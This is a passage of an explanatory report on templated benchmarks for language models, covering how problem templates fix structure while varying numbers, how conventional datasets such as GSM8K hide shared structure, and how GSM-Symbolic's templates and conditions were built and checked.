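# Testing language-model generalisation with fixed problem structures and varied numbers

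## What is a problem template, and what does it keep fixed?

A templated benchmark is a test for language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT. Its designer writes each problem once, with blanks in place of the numbers, and then fills the blanks many times. The resulting problems have the same wording and require the same calculation, but their numbers differ. Most tests of language models are instead fixed collections of problems that people wrote separately. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 14 templated benchmarks among the 60 they studied, including some they had sought out to have enough for comparison.

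### Benchmarks, scores and GSM8K

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a common way to compare methods. The dataset represents a task, such as solving arithmetic word problems, and the metric reduces the results to one number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that the test data must be separate from the training data, since a model may be able to reproduce an answer it was trained on but could not have worked out.

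*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks scoring into three steps: selecting the problems, scoring each response, and combining the scores. Usually, the tester uses every problem, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean, which is the model's accuracy. On a test of 1,319 problems, 1,253 right answers give an accuracy of 95%.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K. The dataset's page on the hosting site Hugging Face lists 8,792 problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. Hired writers produced the problems, and other workers solved them again as a check. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 hair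 clips in April and half as many in May. The question is how many she sold altogether, and the answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

The tester usually shows the model a few solved examples and asks it to solve the problem step by step. A program then picks out the final number and compares it with the stored answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many tasks, scored GSM8K by this kind of exact match. The steps are not scored. Cobbe and colleagues observed that some solutions reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and these still score 1.

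GSM8K was difficult for the models of 2021 but is easy for today's. According to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, leading models had reached about 95% by the start of 2025, and some developers had stopped reporting the score. Errors in the questions caused part of the remaining gap. For example, one question has ten stalls with twenty cows in each, then distributes new cows among "the twenty stalls". GSM8K matters for templated benchmarks mainly because the best-known of them was built from it.

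### A template and its instances

A shopkeeper often has to work out how much change to give a buyer who pays for some pens. As a template, this problem has four parts.

| Part | Pen template |
|---|---|
| Text | A buyer pays *c* cents for *n* pens at *p* cents each. How much change is due, in cents? |
| Parameters and their allowed values | *p*: 5, 10, 15, … 95; *n*: 2 to 12; *c*: 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 |
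| Condition | *c* > *n* × *p* |
| Answer rule | *c* − *n* × *p* |

A *template*, then, is a problem text with blanks, together with the allowed values for each blank, the conditions they must meet and a rule that computes the answer. Each blank is a *parameter*. (The word has nothing to do here with the "parameters" of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts.) Filling every blank gives one concrete problem, an *instance*:

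| Instance | *p* | *n* | *c* | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | 200 | A buyer pays 200 cents for 4 pens at 30 cents each. How much change is due, in cents? | 80 |
| B | 45 | 7 | 500 | A buyer pays 500 cents for 7 pens at 45 cents each. How much change is due, in cents? | 185 |
| C | 85 | 11 | 1,000 | A buyer pays 1,000 cents for 11 pens at 85 cents each. How much change is due, in cents? | 65 |

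The allowed values permit 19 × 11 × 4 = 836 combinations, and 470 of them satisfy the condition. In the other 366, the buyer has too little money or exactly enough, so there is no change to ask about. The condition is therefore as much a part of the problem as the text is.

Published templates contain a question with blanks, conditions on the values that fill them, and a rule for calculating the answer. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark made from 100 GSM8K problems. A cook peels N1 shrimps a minute and sautés N2 of them in T minutes; how long will it take to peel and sauté TOTAL shrimps? Both N1 and N2 must divide TOTAL, so that the answer is a whole number, and the answer rule is TOTAL/N1 + (TOTAL/N2) × T. With 120 shrimps, six peeled a minute and thirty sautéed every ten minutes, the answer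 is 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. The cook's name and the food are also blanks, filled from lists of permitted words.

Language researchers have long used templates. Mondorf and colleagues contrast mathematical templates with simpler ones, such as a sentence about ordering food from a restaurant with slots for the food and the restaurant. Filling those slots changes only the words, and no answer depends on the choice. A mathematical template also includes the reasoning that leads from the filled blanks to the answer, so a computer can generate a new problem and its solution together.

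### Structure, homogeneity and variability

The *structure* of a problem consists of its quantities, the relations between them and the steps that lead to the answer, but not the particular numbers. In the pen problem, the quantities are a price, a number of pens, a payment and the change. The cost equals the price times the number of pens, and the change equals the payment minus the cost. The steps are one multiplication and one subtraction. Instances A, B and C share this structure.

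*Homogeneity* is the degree to which the problems in a set share one structure. One simple measure is the share of all possible pairs of problems whose structures match. The 470 pen problems score 1. GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 instances of each of its 100 templates, scores only about 0.01 if no two templates share a structure, because nearly all of its 12.5 million pairs join instances of different templates. A templated benchmark can therefore be very mixed as a whole, even though the instances of each template share one structure, and its designer knows which instances belong to which template.

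*Variability* is how the problems in a set differ, and by how much. A description of it needs both, so "the numbers vary" is not enough. In the pen set, the price takes 19 values up to 95 cents, the buyer buys 2 to 12 pens, the correct answer ranges from 5 to 990 cents, and the wording never changes. Two designers could start from the same text and produce sets with very different variability by choosing different ranges.

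Whether a set of problems is homogeneous depends on how the problems are described. If a tank holds *c* litres and someone draws *n* buckets of *p* litres each, *c* − *n* × *p* litres are left. This problem has the same equation as the pen problem but a different story, so a set containing both is homogeneous only if the description leaves out the story.

The opposite case, in which two problems share a story but not an equation, occurs in published data. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) reproduces a problem from TemplateGSM, a set of several million problems that a computer generated by filling in templates written by GPT-4. In it, Rosy Plascencia sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May. The story is Natalia's with different goods, and 119 happens to be half of 238. But this problem states the May figure, so the solver only adds two given numbers, while Natalia's gives it only as "half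 as many", so the solver must divide first. Because the definition of structure includes the steps, the two problems have different structures.

### What a designer can vary

A designer can change much more than the numbers. The pen problem gives an example of each kind of change.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Names and objects | "Omar pays 200 cents for 4 stamps …" | None |
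| Numbers | Instance A becomes instance B | None, as long as the same steps still work |
| Wording | "At 30 cents a pen, what does a buyer of 4 pens get back from 200 cents?" | None, if the text gives the same information |
| Number of clauses | "Every pen after the tenth costs 5 cents less." | Usually adds quantities and steps |
| Solution method | "At what price would 4 pens leave 80 cents from 200?" | Changes it |

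People usually mean changes of the first three sorts when they speak of different versions of one problem. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), for example, a short puzzle about a family has blanks only for the numbers of brothers and sisters, and the paper treats both structure and difficulty as constant across the versions. Constant difficulty is a further assumption, because the definition of structure doesn't guarantee that 11 × 85 is as easy as 4 × 30.

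Changes to a problem's clauses are harder to classify. Mirzadeh and colleagues took a problem about a telephone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and made easier and harder versions by deleting the price drop or by adding a further drop and a discount. They note that an extra clause does not always add exactly one step. They also added irrelevant clauses. In one such problem, a boy picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis on three days, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The total is still 190, because size does not affect the count. The steps are the same, but the solver has to recognise that the answer rule ignores one of the quantities in the text. On the strict definition, this is a slight change of structure.

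Changing the numbers in a problem can change its structure even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a telephone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31, but an eight-minute call takes a single multiplication, 8 × 0.60 = $4.80. A designer who wants every instance to call for the same steps has to add the condition that the call lasts longer than ten minutes. Mondorf and colleagues found a more extreme case in a set of engineering templates. In one, a two-valued parameter determined whether the question asked for the load a rod could bear or the amount it would stretch. They split such templates in two.

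A condition on the range is an easy repair when the designer can see the boundary. A harder case comes from Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, who had mathematically trained doctoral students edit 279 competition problems in two ways. A "simple perturbation" leaves the original method of solution usable. A "hard perturbation" is an equally small edit after which the original method fails. One original problem asks for every whole number *n* with

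⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The solution separates even from odd numbers. For even *n* the left side is 0. For odd *n*, written as 2*m* + 1, it comes to exactly *m*, so *m* = 2 and *n* = 5. The edited problem replaces 4 with 9 and 2 with 3, and asks for the smallest *n*. Now the division into even and odd is useless. The solver must sort numbers by their remainder on division by 3, and the left side no longer simplifies to a single letter. Numbers that 3 divides give 0. Numbers of the form 3*k* + 1 give ⌊(6*k* + 1)/9⌋, which equals 2 when *k* is 3 or 4, and numbers of the form 3*k* + 2 never give 2. That leaves 10 and 13, and the answer is 10.

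Apart from the final request, the two problems share the text ⌊*n*²/*a*²⌋ − ⌊*n*/*a*⌋² = 2, with *a* equal to 2 or 3. By the definition above, their structures differ because the solution steps are different, even though the relations between the quantities are the same. A designer who looked only at the equation's form would put both problems in one template.

Huang and colleagues point out that large numbers may rule out a brute-force solution and force the solver to find a general rule. For example, it is easy to calculate the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it makes more sense to notice that the remainders repeat every three powers.

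Measures of textual similarity do not detect such changes. When Huang and colleagues used each hard perturbation as a query, a standard program for comparing the meaning of texts nearly always ranked the right original first among all 279. The average score was 0.986 for the hard perturbations and 0.995 for the simple ones, where 1 would mean first place every time. Someone has to solve the problems, or at least think through how to solve them, to know whether the structure is unchanged.

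That work is light for the pen template, and one multiplication and one subtraction always suffice within its allowed values. Suppose a model answers instances A and B correctly but gives 75 for instance C, where the correct change is 65. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a similar pattern, with lower scores when only the numbers in a problem changed. Researchers usually attribute such a failure to the numbers because the structure stayed fixed, and the central claim made for templated benchmarks is that they can do so.

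## What do conventional datasets leave unknown about their problems?

People write the problems in a conventional dataset separately, so it usually has one instance of each structure and no record of which problems share a structure. If such a dataset contained only instance C of the pen problem, a model that answered 75 instead of 65 would score 0 whether it had misread the question, chosen the wrong steps or worked out 11 × 85 as 925.

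### One problem per structure

Suppose two models take a test of ten problems, each with its own structure. Model S fails every problem that needs division, whatever the numbers, and four of the ten do. Model N always chooses the right steps but makes arithmetic mistakes with about four in ten sets of numbers. Both can expect to score 6 out of 10, and if both do, their scores don't show that they fail for different reasons. The tester can see the difference only by drawing ten new sets of numbers for each structure. Model S would then fail all ten versions of each division problem and solve the rest, while Model N would fail about four versions of every problem.

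| | Original test | New instances of the six structures without division | New instances of the four structures with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 for each | 0 of 10 for each |
| Model N | 6 of 10 | about 6 of 10 for each | about 6 of 10 for each |

The difference matters in practice. A calculator would cure model N and do nothing for model S.

The argument also has a short mathematical form. Let *q* be a model's chance of solving a random instance of one structure, and let *Q* be the average of *q* over all the structures, which is the model's expected accuracy. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result, a measure of how much results differ from one another, is then a sum:

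*Q*(1 − *Q*) = average of *q*(1 − *q*) + variance of *q* between structures.

The average of *q*(1 − *q*) measures how much results vary with the numbers within a structure. For both models *Q* is 0.6, so the total is 0.24. Model S has a *q* of 1 for six structures and 0 for four, so its sum is 0 + 0.24. Model N has a *q* of 0.6 for every structure, so its sum is 0.24 + 0. A tester with one instance per structure can estimate the total but neither term, and a larger dataset of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise.

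Wording may also cause a model to fail. A model that could not interpret "change due" would fail every instance of the pen template, just as model S fails every instance that needs a division. Varying the numbers therefore separates failures of arithmetic from the rest, but separating failures of wording from failures of structure also requires writing each structure in several ways.

Comparing a dataset's large-number problems with its small-number ones does not isolate the effect of number size, because separately written problems differ in many ways at once. A problem about a city's population has larger numbers than one about pens, and probably different words and steps too.

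Researchers have sometimes separated the causes of wrong answers by testing the parts of a problem on their own. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) did this for problems of one or two steps, which the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning ("CoT", or chain of thought). One version asked only for the calculation that solves the problem, and another only for the value of an expression such as 12 × (50/60). The paper reports that the models were much better at setting up the calculation than at carrying it out. A low score on the original problems could therefore look like poor reasoning when the errors were in the arithmetic. Arithmetic is unusually hard without written steps, so the gap between the two skills may be different for models that write them out.

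### Shared queries in training and test data

A second problem arises when a dataset doesn't record which items are alike and similar ones end up in both the training and test data. Text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a database query in SQL, is a clear example. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the usual split kept the same question from appearing in both sets but allowed nearly identical queries to do so. "What states border Texas?" could be in the training data and "What states border Massachusetts?" in the test data, even though their queries differ only in the state's name.

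They compared this *question split* with a *query split*. To make the query split, they replaced the names and values in every query with placeholders, grouped the queries that then matched, and kept each group and all its questions on one side of the split. They also built a deliberately limited program that chose a query from its training data and filled the placeholders with words from the question, so it could never produce a new kind of query. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of this program and of a neural network that wrote queries word by word and could copy names from the question.

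| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Fill-in program: question split | Fill-in program: query split | Copying network: question split | Copying network: query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

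On Advising, the fill-in program beat the network even though it could not generalise. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues calculated that a perfect version of the program would score 69% on ATIS's question split, 78% on GeoQuery's and 100% on Advising's. These scores are the share of test questions whose query was already in the training data. The network also made mistakes by reusing queries. On Advising's query split, 675 of its 705 answers reproduced a query from elsewhere in the dataset that did not fit the question.

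Academic has almost as many queries as questions, so its two splits are nearly the same and the scores on them barely differ. New queries were hard, though, in two other datasets with little repetition, one about films and one about businesses, where the network scored only 9% and 4% on the query split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspected that Academic was easy because its questions are simple and all begin with "return me".

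If a dataset covers everything that users will ask, a question split measures whether a system copes with new phrasings, which is a real difficulty. It does not measure whether a system that has learned to list a professor's courses and to list Friday's courses can list that professor's Friday courses.

The result also depends on what counts as the same query. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison with logical forms, an older notation for the meaning of questions, the choice of split made little difference. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms, so a split by logical form may put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

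Later researchers used different criteria to separate problems. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a database split, which keeps the test databases out of training. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masked table and column names as well as values, because queries that look up different things can have the same form.

### Early measures of likeness between word problems

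Researchers working on arithmetic word problems had run into the same trouble, and they responded by directly measuring how alike the problems were. Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues (2016) assembled 3,320 word problems in *MAWPS* and defined two measures of similarity, each averaged over all pairs of problems in a set.

*Lexical overlap* compares the words of two problems. It is the number of single words and pairs of neighbouring words that appear in both problems, divided by the number that appear in either. *Template overlap* compares their equations. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues use "template" to mean an equation with letters in place of numbers, which this report calls an "equation form". For example, (12 × 2) + 7 and (6 × 15) + 105 both have the form (*a* × *b*) + *c*. A pair of problems scores 1 if the forms match and 0 otherwise. A dataset's average score is the share of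 matching pairs, which is the measure of homogeneity used above, except that here only the equation counts as structure. It ranged from 37% for a set of addition and subtraction problems to 3% for a mixed set of algebra problems.

To see whether overlap affected scores, researchers used a program to select half of each of two datasets, keeping one kind of overlap low. They then trained and tested a different solver on each selected half. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

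| Dataset | All problems | Random half | Half with low lexical overlap | Half with low template overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 72.2 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| SimulEq-S | 68.7 | 66.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 |

The random half is the fair comparison because having less training data lowers the score by itself. Compared with that half, low lexical overlap lowered the score by 3.6 and 5.7 points. Low template overlap lowered it by 6.9 points on SimulEq-S, where the selection reduced the overlap from 12.5% to 2.9%, but barely at all on SingleEq, where the overlap fell only from 17.9% to 11%. Some of the loss may not be due to lower overlap, because a program that avoids repetition picks unusual problems, and these may be harder anyway.

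Three pairs of problems show that neither measure captures structure by itself. The first pair is instances A and B of the pen template. The second is instance A and an instance of the tank problem: "A tank holds 200 litres. Someone draws 4 buckets of 30 litres each. How many litres are left?" The third comes from *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021). In both of its problems, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The question in one is how many pens Jack has now, and in the other how many Mary has. Lexical overlap here ignores punctuation and capitals.

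| Pair | Same steps? | Template overlap | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen instances A and B | Yes | 1 | 0.59 |
| Pen instance A and the tank | Yes | 1 | 0.11 |
| Jack's pens and Mary's pens | No (8 − 3 and 5 + 3) | 0 | 0.89 |

Lexical overlap is highest for the only pair of problems that require different steps. Template overlap classifies all three pairs correctly, but computing it requires a correct equation for every problem, and it doesn't account for anything in the story that might make the equation hard to find.

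Miao, Liang and Su (2021) introduced the ASDiv dataset and a better measure of wording diversity in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*. They first removed common words such as "the" and replaced people's names and all quantities with symbols. A problem's *lexicon usage diversity* is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar other problem, where similarity depends on shared runs of up to four words. A problem that differs from another only in its names and numbers scores 0.

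Comparing each problem with its closest match reveals duplicates that an average over all pairs would hide. Suppose a set of 1,000 problems consists of 500 pairs of duplicates. These are 500 of 499,500 possible pairs, so they raise the average similarity by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet every problem has a diversity of 0. Miao and colleagues found that 85% of the 37,000 problems in MathQA had a diversity of 0, and one group of 105 shared a single sentence pattern. In three smaller datasets, between 20% and 28% of problems had a diversity of 0. A solver reached 86% on a cleaned part of MathQA but 68% on the arithmetic problems in ASDiv, which Miao and colleagues had pruned of near-copies.

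They concluded that low diversity inflates scores. Their own results show that other factors also affect scores, because the same solver got 36% on the whole of ASDiv, whose diversity is almost the same as that of its arithmetic part (0.49 against 0.50). The whole set also includes geometry, number patterns and other kinds of problem that the solver was not built for.

The measure also treats the problems about Jack's pens and Mary's pens as duplicates, since they differ only in a name. Miao and colleagues compared problems only within the same type, such as addition or subtraction. These two problems would then not be compared, but an assistant had to label the types by hand.

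Patel and colleagues took the objection further with a new dataset, SVAMP, whose 1,000 problems are variations on 100 from ASDiv. SVAMP scores lower on the diversity measure than ASDiv's arithmetic part, 0.22 against 0.50, though it has slightly more equation forms, 26 against 19. The best solver got 82.2% of ASDiv's arithmetic problems right but only 43.8% of SVAMP's, so a dataset with more varied wording is not necessarily a harder or better test. Patel and colleagues also deleted the final question from the test problems, leaving only the story. Solvers still got up to 64.4% of ASDiv's arithmetic problems and 77.7% of MAWPS problems right. In those datasets, a story about giving something away usually leads to the same question, and this regularity does not show up in word counts or equation counts.

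### Audits of current benchmarks

The solvers in these studies learned from datasets that the researchers could inspect. Today's language models learn from vast collections of text that may include a test problem or a close copy, so developers search for overlap by matching text. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which presents a set of research-level mathematics problems, reports no run of 14 identical words shared with any of five benchmarks. It notes that this method does not detect paraphrases or translations. The method can also miss copies with changed numbers. Instances A and B of the pen template share no run longer than nine words ("cents each how much change is due in cents"), so a search for 14-word runs would not match them.

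Searching for shorter runs of shared words finds more overlap between test and training problems. *Concise-9B* (2026), which trained a model to reason more briefly, checked its test problems for eight-word runs or openings that matched its training problems, and removed 465 test problems. Most were either competition problems from the MATH dataset that nearly duplicated training problems, or questions in the knowledge test MMLU-Pro that derived from its predecessor, MMLU.

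*LARK* (2026), a study of how to choose training examples, found 31 MATH problems that resembled training problems and kept them. It describes some as companion problems from the same dataset and argues that the training answer never carried over to the test problem. Different answers are a weak safeguard against shared structure, since two instances of one template usually have the same method but different answers. The two papers treated resemblances within MATH in opposite ways, and MATH has no record of problem structures to show which was right.

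*MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics in Bangla, searched for problems with the same text and different numbers. It replaced every number and letter variable with a placeholder and compared 435 test candidates with 1,030 training problems. Only one pair exceeded the matching threshold, and a person had to read it to find that one problem was about the least common multiple and the other about the greatest common divisor, which need different methods.

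Other audits look for similar questions within a benchmark. Most use embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) measured whether the embeddings of a benchmark's questions form clusters, on a scale where 0.5 means a random scatter and values near 1 mean strong clusters. All 15 sets they examined scored above 0.6, including GSM8K at 0.71, the science test GPQA at 0.65 and the world history part of MMLU at 0.90. Near-copies add little information, so a clustered benchmark has fewer independent questions than its size suggests. But the score doesn't show what the questions in a cluster have in common, and two GSM8K problems may lie close together because both are about shopping rather than because they share a structure.

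*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of 66 models to check whether neighbouring problems, those close in meaning, are interchangeable. On the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, a model got both neighbours right or both wrong 62.5% of the time. The rate was the same for pairs that were not neighbours but matched in category and difficulty. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the rates for the two kinds of pair were within half a point of each other. Closeness in meaning therefore reflects a problem's topic and difficulty, but it helps very little in predicting whether a model that solves one problem will solve the other.

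Small subsets of a dataset predict models' scores on the whole set even when no question repeats another, because strong models tend to do well on everything, so accurate predictions don't show that a dataset repeats problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, call two problems redundant if their texts are similar or if the same models tend to get both right. With 200 well-chosen GSM8K problems, they predicted models' scores on the whole set with a typical error of about 0.9 points, against 1.9 for a random 200. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that random subsets ranked the models as well as, or slightly better than, subsets with close neighbours removed.

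Two benchmarks can rank models in nearly the same order even when their questions are quite different. *BenchScope* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the scores of a large group of models on MMLU-Pro and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Among 23 cybersecurity tasks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that similar content accounted for only about 27% of the variation in how closely two tasks agreed on the ranking of models. Agreement in scores is therefore poor evidence of shared structure. Quality checks do not routinely measure similarity between problems either. For example, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, graded 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely developers of strong models use them.

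### Variety from real sources

Still, conventional datasets contain kinds of problem that a designer might never think to write. In the text-to-SQL dataset WikiSQL, a computer generated the questions from templates and people then rephrased them. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that, with table and column names removed, the queries for its 80,654 questions follow only 488 patterns, and one pattern accounts for more than half of the set. ATIS, which began with questions that people asked while booking flights, has 751 patterns in only 5,280 questions. None of WikiSQL's queries combines two tables or places one query inside another. Queries that answer people's own questions often do both, because a traveller who wants the cheapest flight on a certain day asks for it without thinking about the form of the query.

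ASDiv has a similar advantage. Miao and colleagues collected its problems from 28 websites and sorted them into 24 types taught in primary schools, so many teachers and textbook writers helped decide what kinds of word problems it includes. GSM8K also had many writers.

The mix of problems in a conventional dataset depends on its sources. In a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Kjorvezir and colleagues found that mathematics and physics made up 24% and history and computer science 7%, so the average score depends much more on mathematics and physics. Questions written without a plan can also repeat the same tasks. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), several language models freely wrote 420 questions, in which a human reader counted 346 distinct tasks. Most of the repeats were classic puzzles and trivia. Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmarks are not random samples of problem types,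 citing as evidence that models' results on similar questions rise and fall together.

A dataset can sample problem structures unevenly and still cover many of them. Nobody recorded how many structures GSM8K's 1,319 test problems have, but there could be as many as 1,319. GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates cover about 100 at most.

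## How is a templated benchmark built?

To build a template, a designer chooses a problem, marks the parts that may vary, sets a range for each, and writes the conditions and the answer rule. A program then generates instances, and people and programs check them. Mirzadeh and colleagues followed this order to make GSM-Symbolic. For school arithmetic, the first steps are quick, but the conditions and checks need more care because a mistake in a template can recur in every instance.

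### From a problem to a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew their 100 base problems at random from GSM8K's test set. The sample was representative, in that each of their 25 models scored within about five points on it of its score on all 1,319 problems. A designer can also write templates without a base problem. For *FinChain*, Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) listed 58 finance topics, used language models to draft five templates for each, and had experts correct them. For *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had engineers write 150 templates from textbooks and handbooks.

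A base problem gives the designer a known answer to check against, but its errors can carry over to the problems generated from it. According to *ASyMOB* (2025), up to 5–10% of the items in existing mathematics benchmarks have errors in labelling or formatting. In one competition problem, a stray comma had split the answer ½√*x* into two answers, ½ and √*x*. *ASyMOB* corrected the problem before generating new ones from it. One faulty template among 100 can shift a model's accuracy by a full percentage point, compared with less than a tenth of a point for one faulty item among 1,319.

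The designer next marks the parameters. In Natalia's problem (48 hair clips in April, half as many in May), the 48 becomes a blank. The 24 clips for May do not, because that number isn't in the text and the answer rule has to compute it. The word "half" can stay fixed or become a second parameter, with "a third" and "a quarter" as other values. Numbers that are facts, such as the sixty minutes in an hour, must stay fixed.

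Then each parameter needs a range. Mirzadeh and colleagues stayed close to the original numbers because they wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. But their conditions ruled out many values, so they widened the ranges to get enough instances from each template. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later found that the numbers in the generated questions are larger than those in the base problems.

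Divisibility, a common condition in GSM-Symbolic, keeps answers whole and can also remove an ambiguity. In the cook's problem from the first section, suppose the cook has 110 shrimps, peels ten a minute and sautés twenty every ten minutes. The answer rule gives 11 + 5.5 × 10 = 66 minutes, a whole number. But a real cook would need a sixth batch for the last ten shrimps, and it would take as long as the others, so 71 minutes is at least as good an answer. The template avoids this ambiguity by requiring the batch size to divide the total.

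Once a template has an answer rule, a program fills in its blanks. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided their 5,000 questions into 50 tests, each with one version of every problem.

### How conditions change the mix of numbers

Mondorf and colleagues print the cook's template with its original number ranges. The cook peels 4 to 15 shrimps a minute, sautés batches of 20 to 50 in steps of 5, spends 5 to 20 minutes on each batch, and has 60 to 200 shrimps in steps of 10. These ranges allow 12 × 7 × 16 × 15 = 20,160 combinations. Only 2,096 of them, about one in ten, meet the two divisibility conditions.

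If the program draws combinations at random and discards the invalid ones, some totals occur more often than others, although a designer reading the ranges would expect each of the 15 to appear in 6.7% of instances. The totals occur as follows.

| Total | Peeling rates that divide it | Batch sizes that divide it | Valid combinations | Share of all valid combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 2 | 192 | 9.2% |
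| 70 | 4 | 1 | 64 | 3.1% |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 128 | 6.1% |
| 90 | 5 | 2 | 160 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 144 | 6.9% |
| 120 | 7 | 3 | 336 | 16.0% |
| 140 | 5 | 2 | 160 | 7.6% |
| 150 | 4 | 3 | 192 | 9.2% |
| 160 | 4 | 2 | 128 | 6.1% |
| 180 | 7 | 3 | 336 | 16.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 256 | 12.2% |
| 110, 130, 170, 190 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The number of valid combinations for each total is the product of the two counts and 16, the number of possible cooking times. Four totals never occur, because no allowed batch size divides them. The totals 120 and 180 have many divisors and appear in about a third of the valid combinations. Of 50 random instances, about 16 would have one of these two totals, compared with 7 if every total in the range were equally likely.

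The distribution of peeling rates changes too. Rates of 11 and 13 never occur, since 11 divides only the total 110 and 13 only 130. Rates of 5 and 10 divide every total and make up 41% of the valid combinations instead of 17%. The conditions also link parameters that the designer set separately. For example, a cook who peels nine shrimps a minute always has 90 or 180 of them. Only the cooking time stays evenly distributed, because no condition involves it.

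Changing how the program draws the numbers can even out one parameter but not all of them. If the program first picks one of the eleven possible totals with equal probability, and then a peeling rate and a batch size that divide it, the totals 120 and 180 together fall to 18% of instances. But batches of 35 double from about 7% to 14%, because 35 is the only batch size that divides 70. To get a total of 110, the designer would have to allow new batch sizes, such as 22 or 55.

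Divisibility is an unusually strict condition. Mondorf and colleagues print a FinChain template next to the cook's in which the solver must work out how much tax a company paid in cash, given its tax expense and the taxes it owed at the start and end of the year. The taxes owed at the end must be at least as large as those at the start, which keeps 95% of the 24,786 combinations. The pen template falls between the two. It requires the buyer to pay more than the cost, which keeps 56% of combinations and raises the share with a payment of 1,000 cents from a quarter to 44%. To state how the numbers vary, a designer therefore has to count the valid combinations, since the list of ranges can be badly misleading.

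### Checks on GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran automated checks on each template before generating questions from it, including one for original values left in the text. A leftover value is a serious fault because the question would still contain the old number while the answer was calculated from a new one.

Another check tested whether the original values satisfy all the conditions. If a designer allowed Natalia to sell clips only in multiples of five, the original value of 48 would fail. The base problem would then not be an instance of its own template, and comparing the old and new questions would mean comparing two different families of problems.

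They also checked that the answer rule gives the stored answer when it receives the original numbers. This tests the rule on only one set of numbers, so a wrong rule can pass. For example, the rule "April's clips plus 24" for Natalia's problem gives the correct answer of 72 for the original 48 clips, but for 60 clips it gives 84 instead of 90.

After generation, people read ten random instances of each template. This works well for finding faults that affect every instance, but less well for faults that only some numbers trigger, such as a telephone call too short to reach the cheaper rate. If the ten are drawn from the template's 50 instances and five of the 50 are faulty, the reader has a 69% chance of seeing at least one faulty instance. If only one is faulty, the chance is 20%.

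In the last check, a person reviewed again every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This is sensible, because a wrong answer key is a likely explanation when almost every model fails a school problem. But the answers of the models under test then affect which questions get a second look, and this could bias the set in two ways.

First, the rule finds only faults that make models look worse than they are. It misses a wrong answer key that matches a common mistake. In the kiwi problem, where five of the fruits are smaller than average, the correct total is 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues show two models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, that subtracted the five and answered 185. If the person who wrote the template had made the same mistake, 185 would have been marked correct and 190 wrong, and the question would not have been sent back for review.

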